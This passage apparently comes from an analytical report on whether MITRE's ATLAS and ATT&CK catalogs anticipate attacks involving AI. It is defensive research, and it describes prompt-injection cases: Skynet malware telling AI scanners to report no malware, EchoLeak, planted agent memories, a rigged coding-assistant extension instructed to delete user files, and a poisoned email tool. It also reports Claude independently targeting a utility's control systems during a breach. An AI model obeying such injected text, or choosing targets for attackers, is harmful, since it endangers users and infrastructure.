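| Misuse of the victim's own agent | Remote Access Tools | The orders are text that the agent reads | ATLAS has AI Agent, and ATT&CK v20 added prompt injection and data theft through an agent |

ATLAS and ATT&CK seem to have different thresholds for adding an entry. A researcher using only ATLAS would conclude that LAMEHUG and SesameOp each introduced a new technique, while one using only ATT&CK would find two cases of malware communicating through a website. Neither conclusion matches what defenders need, which is some new defenses against LAMEHUG and hardly any against SesameOp.

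### The Mexican and Swiss attacks

Two sets of attacks in 2026 help answer this question. The first is the breach of Mexican government systems from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* summarizes an investigation by the security company Gambit Security, which found that a single attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine government organizations. The attacker used them to scout, run commands, work on exploits and analyze data, as well as to plan. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) reports that the attacker stole 195 million citizen records and 150 gigabytes of data. Gambit found that the attacker combined manual work with AI automation, which saved a lot of time.

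These activities fit the argument against new entries. The attacker used familiar methods on a scale that would once have suggested a team. MITRE added the breach to ATT&CK as a campaign, as it had done with GTG-1002.

One episode fits Anthropic's argument better. At one of the targets, a city's water and drainage utility, the attacker got into the office computers and then tried to break into the control systems that run the equipment. AI Era's *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach* quotes the industrial-security company Dragos, which investigated this part separately. Dragos found that Claude "independently identified" the importance of the control systems, judged that they could be a highly valuable target and looked for ways to reach them. If this is right, the model did more here than in GTG-1002, where people chose the organizations to attack. In both cases, though, it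 chose among systems inside a network that a person had pointed it to.

The utility's defenses would not need to change much. The standard advice is still to keep control systems separate from office computers. But a utility may have assumed that someone stealing personal records would ignore its pumps, or would not recognize the systems that control them. That assumption is no longer safe if an agent can point those systems out. The agent changes what a given attacker is likely to attempt, and adding a new technique label would not record that change.

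The second set is the five Swiss attacks with AI agents that The Hacker News reported in November. Four of the five succeeded, but that doesn't mean such attacks succeed 80% of the time, because an organization is more likely to investigate an attack that got in than one its defenses blocked. The cases do support the forecast that more attackers will use agents.

Investigators would also help settle the dispute over labels by publishing how they knew that agents were involved. In GTG-1002, the AI provider could see the agents' activity directly, and Gambit worked from forensic material recovered after the Mexican breach. If the Swiss investigators could recognize an agent from its behavior inside a victim's network during the attack, defenders would have a specific sign to look for, and the case for an ATT&CK entry would be much stronger. If they learned of the agent from a provider or from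 files the attackers left behind, the attack may have looked no different to the victims from one carried out by people.

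## Did the catalog of attacks on AI systems list them before attackers used them?

ATT&CK seldom lists a method before attackers use it, but ATLAS can, because it also includes attacks that only researchers have carried out. MITRE gives every ATLAS entry one of three grades. Feasible means research suggests the attack would work, Demonstrated means someone has shown it in a realistic test, and Realized means an attacker has used it. The entries' dates give a rough idea of how often ATLAS listed an attack before attackers used it.

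The catalog had some relevant entry before nearly all of its recorded real attacks that are recent enough to check. For about half of those attacks, though, the entry was very broad or there was none, and MITRE described the distinctive part of the attack only afterwards.

### Five years of entries

The July 2026 version, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), contains 178 techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE grades 68 of them (38%) as Realized.

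| Year created | Realized | Demonstrated | Feasible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 27 | 23 | 9 | 59 |
| 2022 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 18 |
| 2024 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2025 | 16 | 44 | 2 | 62 |
| 2026, to July | 10 | 17 | 6 | 33 |
| All | 68 | 92 | 18 | 178 |

More than half of the entries date from 2025 or 2026. MITRE created only two in 2024, then 21 on March 12, 2025, most of them about language models. One of the 21 covers a malicious prompt that makes a model copy the prompt into its output, which lets the prompt spread from one AI system to another. Researchers had demonstrated this in March 2024 with an email worm called Morris II. ATLAS listed the technique a year later, but it is still ahead of attackers, since MITRE grades the technique only as Demonstrated.

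The grades show each entry's current status but not when it reached that status. An entry from 2021 that is graded Realized today may already have qualified for that grade when MITRE created it. For example, MITRE created the entry for Training Data Poisoning in 2021, but Twitter users had already taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse in 2016.

Some grades also look too low. MITRE gives Deepfake-Assisted Phishing the lowest grade, Feasible, but cites real frauds in its description of the technique, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million.

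### Entries that cite a real attack

Nine of the 68 Realized entries cite a real attack that MITRE also dates, and only one of the nine entries predates its attack. That entry, AI Software, covers tampering with the software people use to build AI systems, and MITRE dates it to May 2021. In December 2022, 19 months later, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular library for building AI models. Computers that installed the test version of PyTorch that week got the malicious package instead of the real component.

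The other eight entries came between about five and 23 months after the attacks they cite. The longest delay, for AI Service Proxies, depends on which report it is measured from. This entry covers middlemen who resell access to AI models, and it came 23 months after a security company reported in May 2024 that criminals were selling access through stolen accounts. MITRE also cites a February 2026 report on large-scale copying of Anthropic's Claude models, and the delay from that report was five weeks.

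One in nine is probably far too low an estimate of how often ATLAS listed techniques before attackers used them. MITRE often writes an entry because of an attack and cites that attack, so the count includes mostly late entries. MITRE has less reason to add a citation when attackers use a technique that ATLAS already lists. MITRE also links three of the eight late entries to existing ATT&CK techniques. One of these entries covers malware that checks whether it is running on a researcher's test machine, a trick much older than the entry's 2025 date.

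### Starting from the attacks

A fairer count starts with the attacks and checks whether the catalog already had entries for them. MITRE's ATLAS catalog has 68 case studies, but 50 are exercises, mostly by security researchers. Of the 18 real incidents, five began before May 2021, the date of the catalog's oldest entries, which leaves 13 that can be used for this test.

The matches below are based on the descriptions of the attacks and the entries, and another analyst might choose different matches. The last column lists a later MITRE entry only if it describes something distinctive that the earlier entry did not.

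| Attack | Date | Closest earlier entry | Later, closer entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious package for PyTorch | December 2022 | AI Software (May 2021) | |
| Phishing pages with altered logos | December 2022 | Manual Modification (May 2021) | |
| Hijacking of Ray computing clusters | September 2023 | Exploit Public-Facing Application (February 2023) | |
| Theft of accounts for AI models | May 2024 | Valid Accounts (January 2022) | AI Service Proxies (March 2026) |
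| ProKYC, a tool for passing identity checks with fake video | October 2024 | Evade AI Model (May 2021) | Generate Deepfakes (October 2025) |
| Storm-2139's tools for getting around AI safeguards | December 2024 | LLM Jailbreak (October 2023) | |
| Malicious models on Hugging Face | Early 2025 | Unsafe AI Artifacts (May 2021) | Corrupt AI Model (April 2025) |
| Skynet, malware with a hidden prompt | June 2025 | LLM Prompt Injection (October 2023) | |
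| LAMEHUG | June 2025 | None | Generate Malicious Commands (November 2025) |
| SesameOp | July 2025 | None | AI Service API (December 2025) |
| Sabotage of Amazon's coding assistant | July 2025 | AI Software (May 2021) | Deploy AI Agent (January 2026) |
| Fake Postmark email tool | September 2025 | AI Supply Chain Compromise (May 2021) | AI Agent Tool (March 2026) |
| Copying of Claude's abilities | February 2026 | Extract AI Model (May 2021) | |

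ATLAS had a reasonably close entry in advance for six of the 13 attacks, a broad one for five, and none for two. Its success rate is therefore 85% (11 of 13) if the broad entries count and 46% (six) if they don't.

For the six close matches, the catalog listed the technique between six months and almost five years before the attack. The longest lead was for Extract AI Model, which covers querying someone else's model many times and training a new one on its answers. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had done this to Claude, using about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries. The campaigns began before the announcement, so the actual lead was somewhat shorter.

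The sabotage of Amazon's coding assistant shows that a broad entry can leave out what defenders need to look for. In July 2025, someone added code to the assistant's extension for a popular code editor. The code was meant to start an AI agent with plain-English instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources, but a mistake kept it from running. A company that had read the 2021 entry would have known to check updates to its AI software, but not to look for English instructions telling a trusted assistant to harm its user, because the entry for starting an agent on a victim's machine was added six months after the attack.

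The two attacks without an earlier entry, LAMEHUG and SesameOp, were not attacks on AI systems. ATLAS had at least a broad entry in advance for the other 11 attacks. It covered its original subject, attacks on AI systems, better than the uses of AI that MITRE added later.

### How far the dates can be trusted

Some of the dates are wrong. MITRE gives February 2022 as the creation date of its case study on the PyTorch attack, which happened ten months later. The 59 entries dated May 13, 2021 may have been in an earlier version of the catalog, since MITRE dates ATLAS as a whole to October 2020. That would make ATLAS's leads longer.

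Hindsight is a bigger problem, because MITRE revises old descriptions. Nearly every entry from 2021 has a revision date in 2026. The entry on AI software now mentions the PyTorch attack, the sabotage at Amazon and fake packages with names that language models invent. None of this can have been in the 2021 text, which may have been too general to help anyone. A proper test would compare each attack with the wording published before that attack.

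Reorganizing the catalog can also make ATLAS appear to have listed an attack later than it did. In July 2026, MITRE added a technique for publishing poisoned AI material, with variants for datasets, models and agent tools. Several older ID numbers are missing from the catalog, so MITRE probably merged existing entries and gave the combined entry a new date, as it did with parts of ATT&CK in v19.

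If attackers used these techniques earlier without anyone reporting it, the catalog's leads would be shorter, and some techniques could turn out to have been listed only after they were used. The sample is also too small and too selective to give a reliable rate, because it contains only the 13 attacks MITRE chose to write up.

### How many listed attacks became real

The figures so far show how many real attacks ATLAS had listed. A catalog could include every real attack just by listing every attack anyone could imagine, so we also need to know how many of the listed attacks attackers went on to use.

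Of the 59 entries that MITRE dates to 2021, 27 (46%) are now Realized. Attackers had already used some of these methods before MITRE listed them, as with Tay, so the share first used after listing must be lower. The other 32 have no recorded use by attackers after five years. Of the entries from 2025, 26% are Realized, but attackers have had much less time to use them.

The entry on crafting misleading data for an AI model has five variants, and only one, changing the data by hand, is marked Realized. Three of the others rely on optimization, in which the attacker uses an algorithm to find the small change to an image or file that will fool the model, and the fourth inserts a hidden trigger. In the case of the altered logos, criminals edited brand logos on fake websites so that a detection system would not recognize them. This fooled the part of the system that compared logos, but other parts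 still caught the pages. MITRE cites a research paper on the case, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", whose title refers to the mathematics behind the optimized variants.

ATLAS had listed the method that attackers chose, along with four others, three of which had received much more attention from researchers. A defender reading the list in 2021 could have prepared for all five. If they had the budget for only one, the catalog would not have helped them choose, and they might well have picked one of the sophisticated methods.

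An entry without known use isn't necessarily a mistake, because attackers may have used the method without anyone noticing, or defenders may have made it unattractive. Listing an attack that never comes does little harm if defending against it takes few resources. But 110 of the 178 entries are still below Realized, so an ATLAS entry alone is weak evidence that an attack is coming.

### Prompt injection from 2022 to 2026

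Prompt injection got its name in 2022. By December 5 of that year, the security company NCC Group had published an article on it, which MITRE cites. On January 28, 2023, Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp tried it on MathGPT, a public website that used a language model to turn math questions into code and then ran the code. Stumpp typed instructions in place of a question, obtained the site's key to a paid AI service, and was able to overload the site. Stumpp then told the site's operators.

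MITRE added a case study of prompt injection to ATLAS on March 1, 2023, but did not create a technique for it until October 25, almost eight months later. In the meantime, it probably labeled the attack with two general techniques it had added the day before the case study, one for exploiting public websites and one for running commands. ATT&CK also covered ClickFix with general techniques before it had a specific one.

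The October entry distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker types instructions to the model, from indirect injection, in which the instructions are in something else the model reads, such as a web page. The first clear case among MITRE's real incidents came 20 months later, with the Skynet malware of June 2025. The malware contained a message telling any AI tool that examined it to report no malware. Check Point, the security company that discovered Skynet, found that the message did not work on the models it tested.

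The ATLAS entry was 20 months early if the MathGPT case is excluded, but would be nine months late if it counted as an attack. MITRE classes the case as an exercise, presumably because Stumpp reported the problem. Yet when researchers got into the private code of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, in 2020, MITRE classed that as a real incident.

ATT&CK took much longer to list prompt injection. Its two prompt-injection entries came in v20, which MITRE released on October 13, 2026, 1,084 days after the ATLAS entry. During those three years, a security team that used only ATT&CK had no specific label for prompt injection.

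The two catalogs are also hard to reconcile on indirect injection. In July 2026, MITRE still graded it Demonstrated in ATLAS, meaning that ATLAS had no record of an attacker using it. Less than three months later it was in ATT&CK, which normally requires real use. MITRE may have learned of an attack in between or relied on published research.

In 2025, Aim Security found that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, send out a company's private data even if nobody opened the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which the researchers called EchoLeak, and MITRE reports no evidence that attackers had exploited it. The EchoLeak attack closely resembles the invented attack on the accounts office's AI assistant, so ATLAS's case studies included a tested precedent for that scenario before ATT&CK had an entry for it.

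### Catching up with AI agents

MITRE and Zenity developed 14 catalog entries on attacks against AI agents' memory, settings, tools and data, which MITRE dates to September 30, 2025. Researchers had already demonstrated such attacks. For example, the security blog Embrace the Red showed in February 2024 that a shared document could plant false memories in ChatGPT, 19 months before the entry for that attack.

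Thirteen of the 14 are still graded Demonstrated, so ATLAS listed them before any known attacker used them. ATLAS added the 14th, stealing data through an agent's own tools, in the same month that an attacker used it. The attacker copied a tool for Postmark, an email delivery service, published a harmless version, and waited until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week. An update then sent the attacker a hidden copy of every email that users' agents sent with the tool.

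On October 27, MITRE added a Lateral Movement tactic to ATLAS for attackers who move from an AI system to the systems around it. ATT&CK had included the same tactic for years. ATLAS's early entries were mostly about fooling or copying a model, which seldom gives an attacker a route to other machines. Agents can provide one because, as MITRE notes, they often have more permissions than ordinary users.

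It was the fourth tactic MITRE had added to ATLAS since 2022, after Privilege Escalation, Credential Access, and Command and Control. MITRE links all four to existing tactics in ATT&CK, its older catalog. ATT&CK had therefore already described what attackers would try to achieve once AI systems were connected to other systems, though it had few entries for the methods they would use.

MITRE reacted much faster to OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to their messages and other accounts. Between January 25 and February 3, 2026, researchers demonstrated four attacks on it:

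- Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet, some with no login, and could read the passwords and keys stored behind them.
- O'Reilly also published a harmless but rigged add-on, which 16 people downloaded and ran within eight hours.
- The security company DepthFirst showed that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the computer.
- HiddenLayer, another security company, used a web page to plant lasting instructions in the assistant, which would then take further orders from the attacker.

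MITRE had case studies of all four attacks by February 6. Three days later, Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, announced an investigation that mapped the attacks to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. If several attacks require the same step, blocking it stops all of them. Unlike ATLAS's grades, the search for chokepoints ranks known techniques by how much future attackers are likely to need them, which is a modest kind of forecast.

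MITRE dates the ATLAS entries for malicious links and for taking orders through an agent to January 30, two days before DepthFirst's demonstration and four days before HiddenLayer's. A lead this short is not evidence of foresight. The entry on links gives as its example an agent that accepts connections from any website, which is very close to the flaw DepthFirst used, so MITRE had probably either heard about the flaw before DepthFirst published it or put an early date on the entry.

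All four were exercises, but MITRE grades its entry on publishing poisoned agent tools as "Realized" and cites a report of OpenClaw add-ons that stole cryptocurrency.

In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) announced in May that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases and published its first rapid response report. They credit more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques to a project with 16 organizations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks. An accepted method should now appear in ATLAS within about a month, compared with up to six months in ATT&CK.

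Monthly releases can't shorten the time before MITRE learns about an attack. Microsoft discovered SesameOp in July 2025 and published its findings on November 3, and MITRE created the ATLAS entry 51 days later. Most of the delay between discovery and entry came before Microsoft published, when no one outside the investigation could have written an entry.

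## Can a taxonomy point to attacks that nobody has yet seen?

Researchers had already described or demonstrated most of the attacks that ATLAS listed early. It is harder to predict an attack that nobody has yet shown from the way a taxonomy arranges its categories. Such structural prediction has worked for attacks on computer processors, but under conditions that few kinds of intrusion meet. Some attacks on AI assistants come close to meeting them.

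### A tree of processor attacks

A modern processor saves time by working ahead. When a program reaches a decision, such as whether a number is within an allowed range, the processor guesses and starts on the next steps before the outcome is known. It may also continue for a moment after an instruction that turns out to be forbidden. In both cases it discards the results of the steps it should not have taken. But those steps can leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory, and an attacker can sometimes recover secret data by timing later reads.

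The first attacks of this kind, Spectre and Meltdown, became public in 2018, and researchers soon reported variants under a confusing set of names. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) sorts them by cause. Its classification tree first separates Spectre-type attacks, which exploit a wrong prediction, from Meltdown-type attacks, which exploit the moment after a fault. A fault is an error that the processor raises when it can't or isn't allowed to complete an instruction.

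The Spectre side of the tree divides attacks by the component that makes the prediction. Three of the four components learn from past behavior, so the attacker has to train them to predict wrongly. The attacker can do this from inside the victim's program or from another program, using either the same decision point or a different one that the processor mistakes for it. These four ways to train each of three components give 12 combinations. Researchers had already demonstrated eight of them on Intel chips. Canella and colleagues tested the other four, and all of them worked.

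Canella and colleagues ran the same tests on AMD and ARM chips. Their results cover 36 combinations across the three makers, of which 14 were already known to work. Of the remaining 22, 16 worked and six did not. They claim only four new Spectre variants because the other 12 successes were those four, or attacks already known on Intel, repeated on another maker's chips.

The Meltdown branch divides attacks by the type of fault, then divides some of those by the memory permission that the processor fails to enforce in time. Canella and colleagues tried eight types that nobody had properly tested, and two of them leaked data. One bypassed a feature that lets a program lock parts of its own memory. The other bypassed a check that stops a program from reading past the end of a list, and it also worked on AMD chips, which many people had thought immune to Meltdown-type attacks.

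If we count only Intel chips on the Spectre side, six of the 12 empty branches turned out to contain a working attack.

The tree also showed that one attack was mislabeled. Its discoverers had named it Spectre Variant 1.2, but it follows a fault, so it belongs with Meltdown. The label matters because the two types need different defenses. A chip maker can block Meltdown by replacing the forbidden data with a dummy value, while blocking Spectre requires changes to both hardware and software.

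### What the tree missed

A negative result applies only to the chips and the kind of test that produced it, and later studies found effects in some of the branches that had seemed empty. Canella and colleagues had warned that their negative results might mean only that their experiments had failed. They found no leak involving SMAP, a feature that stops the core of the operating system from reading ordinary programs' memory by mistake. Six months later, *Fallout* (2019) reported that breaking the SMAP rule could trigger a related effect, though its researchers did not think an attacker could use it. Canella and colleagues also found no leak from dividing by zero, but *Speculation at Fault* (Hofmann, Vannacci and colleagues, 2023) reported one.

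Other attacks had no branch in the tree. *ZombieLoad* (2019) describes a Meltdown-type attack that picks up data the processor has recently handled, without the attacker specifying an address. According to the paper, all earlier Meltdown-type attacks had needed one. In their final text, Canella and colleagues recommend testing which of the processor's internal buffers leak, and ZombieLoad exploits one of those buffers. But this is weak evidence that the tree can predict attacks, because members of the team had privately told Intel about leakage from that buffer in 2018.

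Researchers revealed a more basic gap by testing processors with random programs. *Hide and Seek with Spectres* (2023) reports that some Intel chips temporarily treat part of a number as zero when that part is not yet available for a division. The researchers believed this was the first documented case of a commercial processor predicting a value. No one could have added a branch for this mechanism to a taxonomy without knowing it existed.

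The tree therefore predicted new techniques but not new mechanisms. Automated searches can have the same weakness. In *Phantom Trails*, de Faveri Tron, Isemann and colleagues warn that searches built on templates of known flaws may find only similar flaws. *TREVEX* (2026) presents a broader search, which looks for any unexpected movement of data between programs that should be separate. The search covered 20 chip designs and found a new attack on AMD processors. According to the same paper, most attacks of this kind have been found by hand.

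### Which intrusions meet the same conditions

Canella and colleagues succeeded partly because they understood the mechanism. They knew that discarded steps leave traces, so they only had to check each empty branch of the taxonomy for the same effect.

The set of combinations was also finite, and it came from the design of the chip rather than from past attacks. *SPEECHMINER* (2019), another study of these flaws, took its tests from the list of exceptions in Intel's manual. Such a list includes every documented exception, whether or not anyone has attacked it, so researchers can see which ones have no known attack. ATT&CK has no equivalent list because it starts from observed attacks.

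The tests were also quick and easy. A researcher can put a known secret on a lab machine, run a short program and see whether the secret leaks. Howard and Longstaff's grid is also finite, but nobody can quickly test each of its 9,240 combinations.

The table applies these conditions to methods discussed earlier, judged by what people could have known before the first known attack.

| Method | Was the mechanism known? | Was there a finite list to check? | Was the test cheap? |
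|---|---|---|---|
| Forged login tokens (Golden SAML) | Yes, from the "golden ticket" | Yes, the login systems that trust a signed token | Yes, on a test network |
| Pasted commands (ClickFix) | Yes, from the Facebook attacks of about 2011 | Partly, since there are few places to paste a command but countless pretexts | Partly, since it requires finding out whether people will obey |
| Repeated login prompts | Only in general terms | Only after companies adopted one-tap approval | No, it requires testing people |
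| Prompt injection against a company's assistant | Yes, from 2022 | Partly, since the assistant's inputs and actions are limited but the wording is not | Yes, though results can vary between attempts |

Golden SAML is the best example of an attack that a taxonomy could have pointed to before anyone had seen it. In 2017, a defender could have listed the login systems that rely on a signing key and asked what an attacker could do with each system's key if it were stolen, as Reiner did for SAML.

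Prompt injection is the most useful match for anticipating new attacks. Suppose the assistant in the accounts office can read emails, shared files, web pages and calendar invitations, and can send emails, share files, delete files, save notes to its memory and run programs. These four inputs and five actions make 20 combinations, and the company can test each one with a harmless instruction. EchoLeak resembles the combination of reading an email and sending data out, and the false memories planted in ChatGPT match the combination of reading a shared file and saving a note. A company could have listed both combinations from the assistant's permissions before hearing of either attack.

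A failed test is much weaker evidence with an AI model than with a processor. If 100 independent attempts at one combination all fail, the success rate for that kind of attempt is below 3% with 95% confidence, by the 3/*n* rule. The rate could still be 1%, which might satisfy an attacker who can send 1,000 emails. Different wording could also work better, and a new version of the model could change the result.

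Some attack methods depend on technology that does not yet exist. No one could have listed the ways to plant a false memory in an AI assistant before assistants had memories. At best, a defender could have carried over an attacker's aim from older systems, as MITRE did when it added Lateral Movement to ATLAS.

Even a correct structural prediction shows only that an attack would work. Canella and colleagues note that researchers had demonstrated most Spectre-type attacks only in controlled environments. Defenders couldn't tell from their tree which variants criminals would use, and ATLAS's list has the same limitation.

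### Estimating what a sample has missed

When nobody can list the combinations, statistics can sometimes estimate how many methods are missing without identifying them. Ecologists estimate the number of undiscovered species this way. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the same approach to software testing, treating a program's different behaviors as species.

The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next observation will be of a new type:

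P(new) ≈ f₁ / N

Here N is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. In an example with invented numbers, a security team records the main method used in each of 400 incidents, with the option to answer "none of these" and describe the method. It finds 60 methods, of which 12 appear once and six appear twice. The estimate is 12/400, or 3%.

To see why this works, suppose one of the 400 incidents is set aside at random. There is a 12 in 400 chance that its method appears in none of the other 399, so that it would have looked new. The next incident should look new about as often, if it comes from the same mix of attacks.

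The Chao1 estimate gives the total number of types, seen and unseen:

Total ≈ S + f₁² / (2f₂)

S is the number of types seen so far, and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. For the invented team, the estimated total is 60 + 144/12, or 72 methods, so about 12 are missing. If the number of methods seen twice had been 24 instead of 6, the estimate would have been only 63. When most rare methods have already turned up a second time, probably few are left to find.

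A method counts as "new" here if it is missing from the team's records, even if ATT&CK already lists it. Suppose five of the 12 methods seen once fit no ATT&CK entry. The same reasoning gives a 5/400, or 1.25%, chance that the next incident will involve another method that is both new to the team and missing from ATT&CK. This is close to the number we most want to know, and the team can calculate it only because it recorded which methods fit no entry.

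The formula's result also means something different when one incident involves several methods, as most do. If f₁ counts methods that appear in only one incident, f₁/N estimates the average number of new methods in the next incident, not the chance that it will include at least one.

### A real test run

Böhme used both estimates on AFL, a program that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of altered inputs. AFL was testing libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image-reading library, and each "species" was a distinct path through the library's code.

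After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them seen once and 70 seen twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would find a new path was 447 divided by 63.6 million, or about 1 in 142,000. The Chao1 estimate of the total number of paths was 4,944 + 447²/140, or about 6,371, so AFL had found an estimated 77.6% of them.

By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was about 18% higher than this final estimate. The 24-hour estimate was about 5,200, which was lower than the number of paths AFL eventually found. These estimates are useful for deciding whether to keep testing, but they changed even with tens of millions of observations. A security team with 400 incidents should expect much less precision.

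An estimate can also put an upper bound on a risk that nobody has yet observed. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if testing has found no errors, the Good–Turing estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one. An unseen error is one kind of new behavior, so it can't be more likely than new behavior in general. Likewise, the invented team's 3% would be an upper bound on the chance of a new and especially dangerous method only if the estimate's assumptions held.

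### Where the estimates fail

Böhme states that the results apply only to inputs that AFL can generate. A security team's estimate would likewise cover only attacks the team can detect. If an attack leaves no trace that the team looks for, it won't appear in f₁, f₂ or the estimated total.

Closed-set labeling creates a worse problem. Suppose the invented team had no "none of these" option and filed its five misfits under common methods. It would then record 55 methods, with seven seen once and six seen twice. The Good–Turing estimate would fall from 3% to 1.75%. Chao1 would give 55 + 49/12, or about 59 methods in total, fewer than the 60 actually in the data.

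Closed-set data can still reveal something about unused entries. Anthropic's study of banned Claude accounts found 482 of the 691 techniques and sub-techniques then in ATT&CK's Enterprise section. With the full counts, we could estimate how many of the other 209 might appear in further accounts. But no amount of such data could reveal a method outside the 691. Verizon's figure for rare techniques, under 2.5%, measures rarity by the number of known programs, so it isn't a Good–Turing estimate.

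The estimates also assume that the next observation comes from the same population as the earlier ones. AFL breaks this assumption because it builds new inputs from earlier ones that worked well. Ten minutes into the run, it had covered 70.5% of the library's code. Böhme's forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3% because AFL's changing choice of inputs had let it reach new code.

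Attackers adapt in a similar way, and they have a reason to choose methods defenders haven't seen. A more capable AI model could change the mix suddenly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of next year's attackers have a new model, and 30% of their attacks use methods missing from the team's records. If the other attackers stay at 3%, the overall chance of a new method is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 30%, or 8.4%. The team couldn't estimate the 30% from its old data. A similar change happens when a company installs its first AI assistant, because its earlier incidents include no prompt injections it could use to estimate how common they will be.

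### AI-discovered flaws in cryptography

A recent discovery tests both approaches. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on December 5 that their researchers, separately testing unreleased models, had found flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they are as old as the cryptographic methods. The companies have told the American government, consider the findings no immediate threat to the public, and are withholding their own methods.

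No known attack uses these weaknesses, so a catalog of observed attacks could not have listed one. The companies have also published nothing that MITRE could turn into an entry. ATLAS is not an obvious place for the weaknesses either, because the target is cryptography rather than an AI system. We can't rule out that someone else found them earlier.

In one respect, the flaws resemble the empty branches in the processor tree. The internet relies on a limited number of cryptographic methods, and anyone could have listed them and asked whether each could be broken. Cryptographers have always done this, and Anthropic notes that people come to trust such systems after repeated attempts to break them fail. But cryptographers had no easy test, because someone had to find the mathematical weakness, and a failed search didn't show that there was none. If AI greatly reduces the effort these searches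 take, structural prediction could become practical for kinds of attack where it used to be hopeless.

Because two companies searched separately, the overlap between their findings could also help estimate how many flaws remain. If each had found five flaws and four were the same, a standard estimate of the total would be 5 × 5/4, or about six. These counts are invented, since the companies have not published theirs or reported any overlap. The estimate would be too low if both companies' models were good at finding the same kinds of flaw.

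An attack that used one of the weaknesses might still fit an old ATT&CK label. The companies have not named the algorithms, so any example is hypothetical. Suppose one weakness let an attacker forge the signature on a login token without stealing the key. An analyst could use the label for forged SAML tokens that MITRE created after SolarWinds. One of the usual detection methods, looking for tokens that the identity server has no record of issuing, would still work. But guarding the signing key would no longer prevent the attack, and the targeted company would have to replace the algorithm.

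The label would therefore be accurate but omit what defenders most needed to know. By the standards of Strom and colleagues, the attack might justify a separate entry because attackers perform it differently and defenders prevent it differently. Whether the mechanism is also new depends on the mathematics that the companies are withholding. They may have found an unknown kind of weakness, or applied a known kind of reasoning to an algorithm where nobody had made it work.

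Defenders already have a replacement. The American standards agency NIST has approved "post-quantum" cryptography, which was designed for a different threat, future quantum computers. It relies on different mathematics, and Anthropic says the new weaknesses do not affect it. Both companies plan to move their systems to it by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

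## What do AI misuse evaluations built on taxonomies measure, and what do they miss?

Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic flaws while testing unreleased models, and nobody could have written an answer key for those tests beforehand. Most misuse evaluations, which test how much a model could help someone break into computer systems, are narrower. Many check whether a model can carry out methods that ATT&CK already lists. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, companies often use ATT&CK and similar lists to work out how AI might help attackers. That makes the lists a natural source of test questions too.

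### From a catalog to a score

Researchers turn an attack taxonomy into a test by choosing some of its techniques and writing a task for each. They then score an AI model on the tasks and report how much of the taxonomy the tasks cover.

Anurin, Ng and colleagues did this in *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024). The benchmark has 15 challenges, in each of which a model types commands into a small test network to find a secret string called a flag. One challenge involves taking over another user's remote connection, and another involves finding a deleted user account.

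Anurin and colleagues say that 3CB's 15 challenges cover all 14 tactics then in ATT&CK. But the version they used had 637 techniques and sub-techniques, so the challenges sample only about 2% of them, and they acknowledge that the coverage has to grow. A later survey, *LLM agents security duality* (2026), lists the coverage of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as 100%, because it solved all 15 challenges. Someone who read only the survey could easily think that GPT-4o had mastered ATT&CK.

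Even the claim about tactics depends on how the challenges are labeled. The list of challenges covers 13 tactics, with two challenges under Privilege Escalation, two under Defense Evasion and none under Resource Development. In the results, one of the Defense Evasion challenges instead has the ID of a Resource Development technique, which would bring the count to 14. MITRE has since split Defense Evasion in two, so the count would need rechecking under the current version.

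The scoring rule in 3CB is generous. Anurin and colleagues gave each model at least ten tries at a challenge and counted it as capable if it succeeded once, because they reasoned that an attacker with more computing power could probably find a better way to prompt it. Under this rule, a model that succeeds on one try in ten has a 65% chance of passing in ten tries. The required command format also affected results. GPT-4o's completion rate was 24.7 percentage points higher with one common format than with another.

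*OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) describes MITRE's own framework, which includes three very different tests, one of them a multiple-choice exam. Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats* reports that the exam's short version has 30 questions on 44 ATT&CK techniques and that a longer version has 183 questions. Some questions in the short version must therefore count toward more than one technique. DeepSeek-R1 got 91.8% on the longer version. A model gets credit for a correct answer whether or not it could carry out the attack.

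Another OCCULT test compares models with BloodHound, an existing program that maps possible routes to powerful accounts on a company network. The third test places the model in a simulated network. MITRE's staff told Infosecurity Magazine that they wanted to measure how well a model performs a task, how it adapts and how visible it is to defenders. Cyber Security News reported that in an exercise on spreading between machines, one of Meta's Llama models finished in eight steps and left 32 traces, while another model, Command R+, took 34 steps and left 200. A pass-or-fail score would not record this difference, which matters to defenders.

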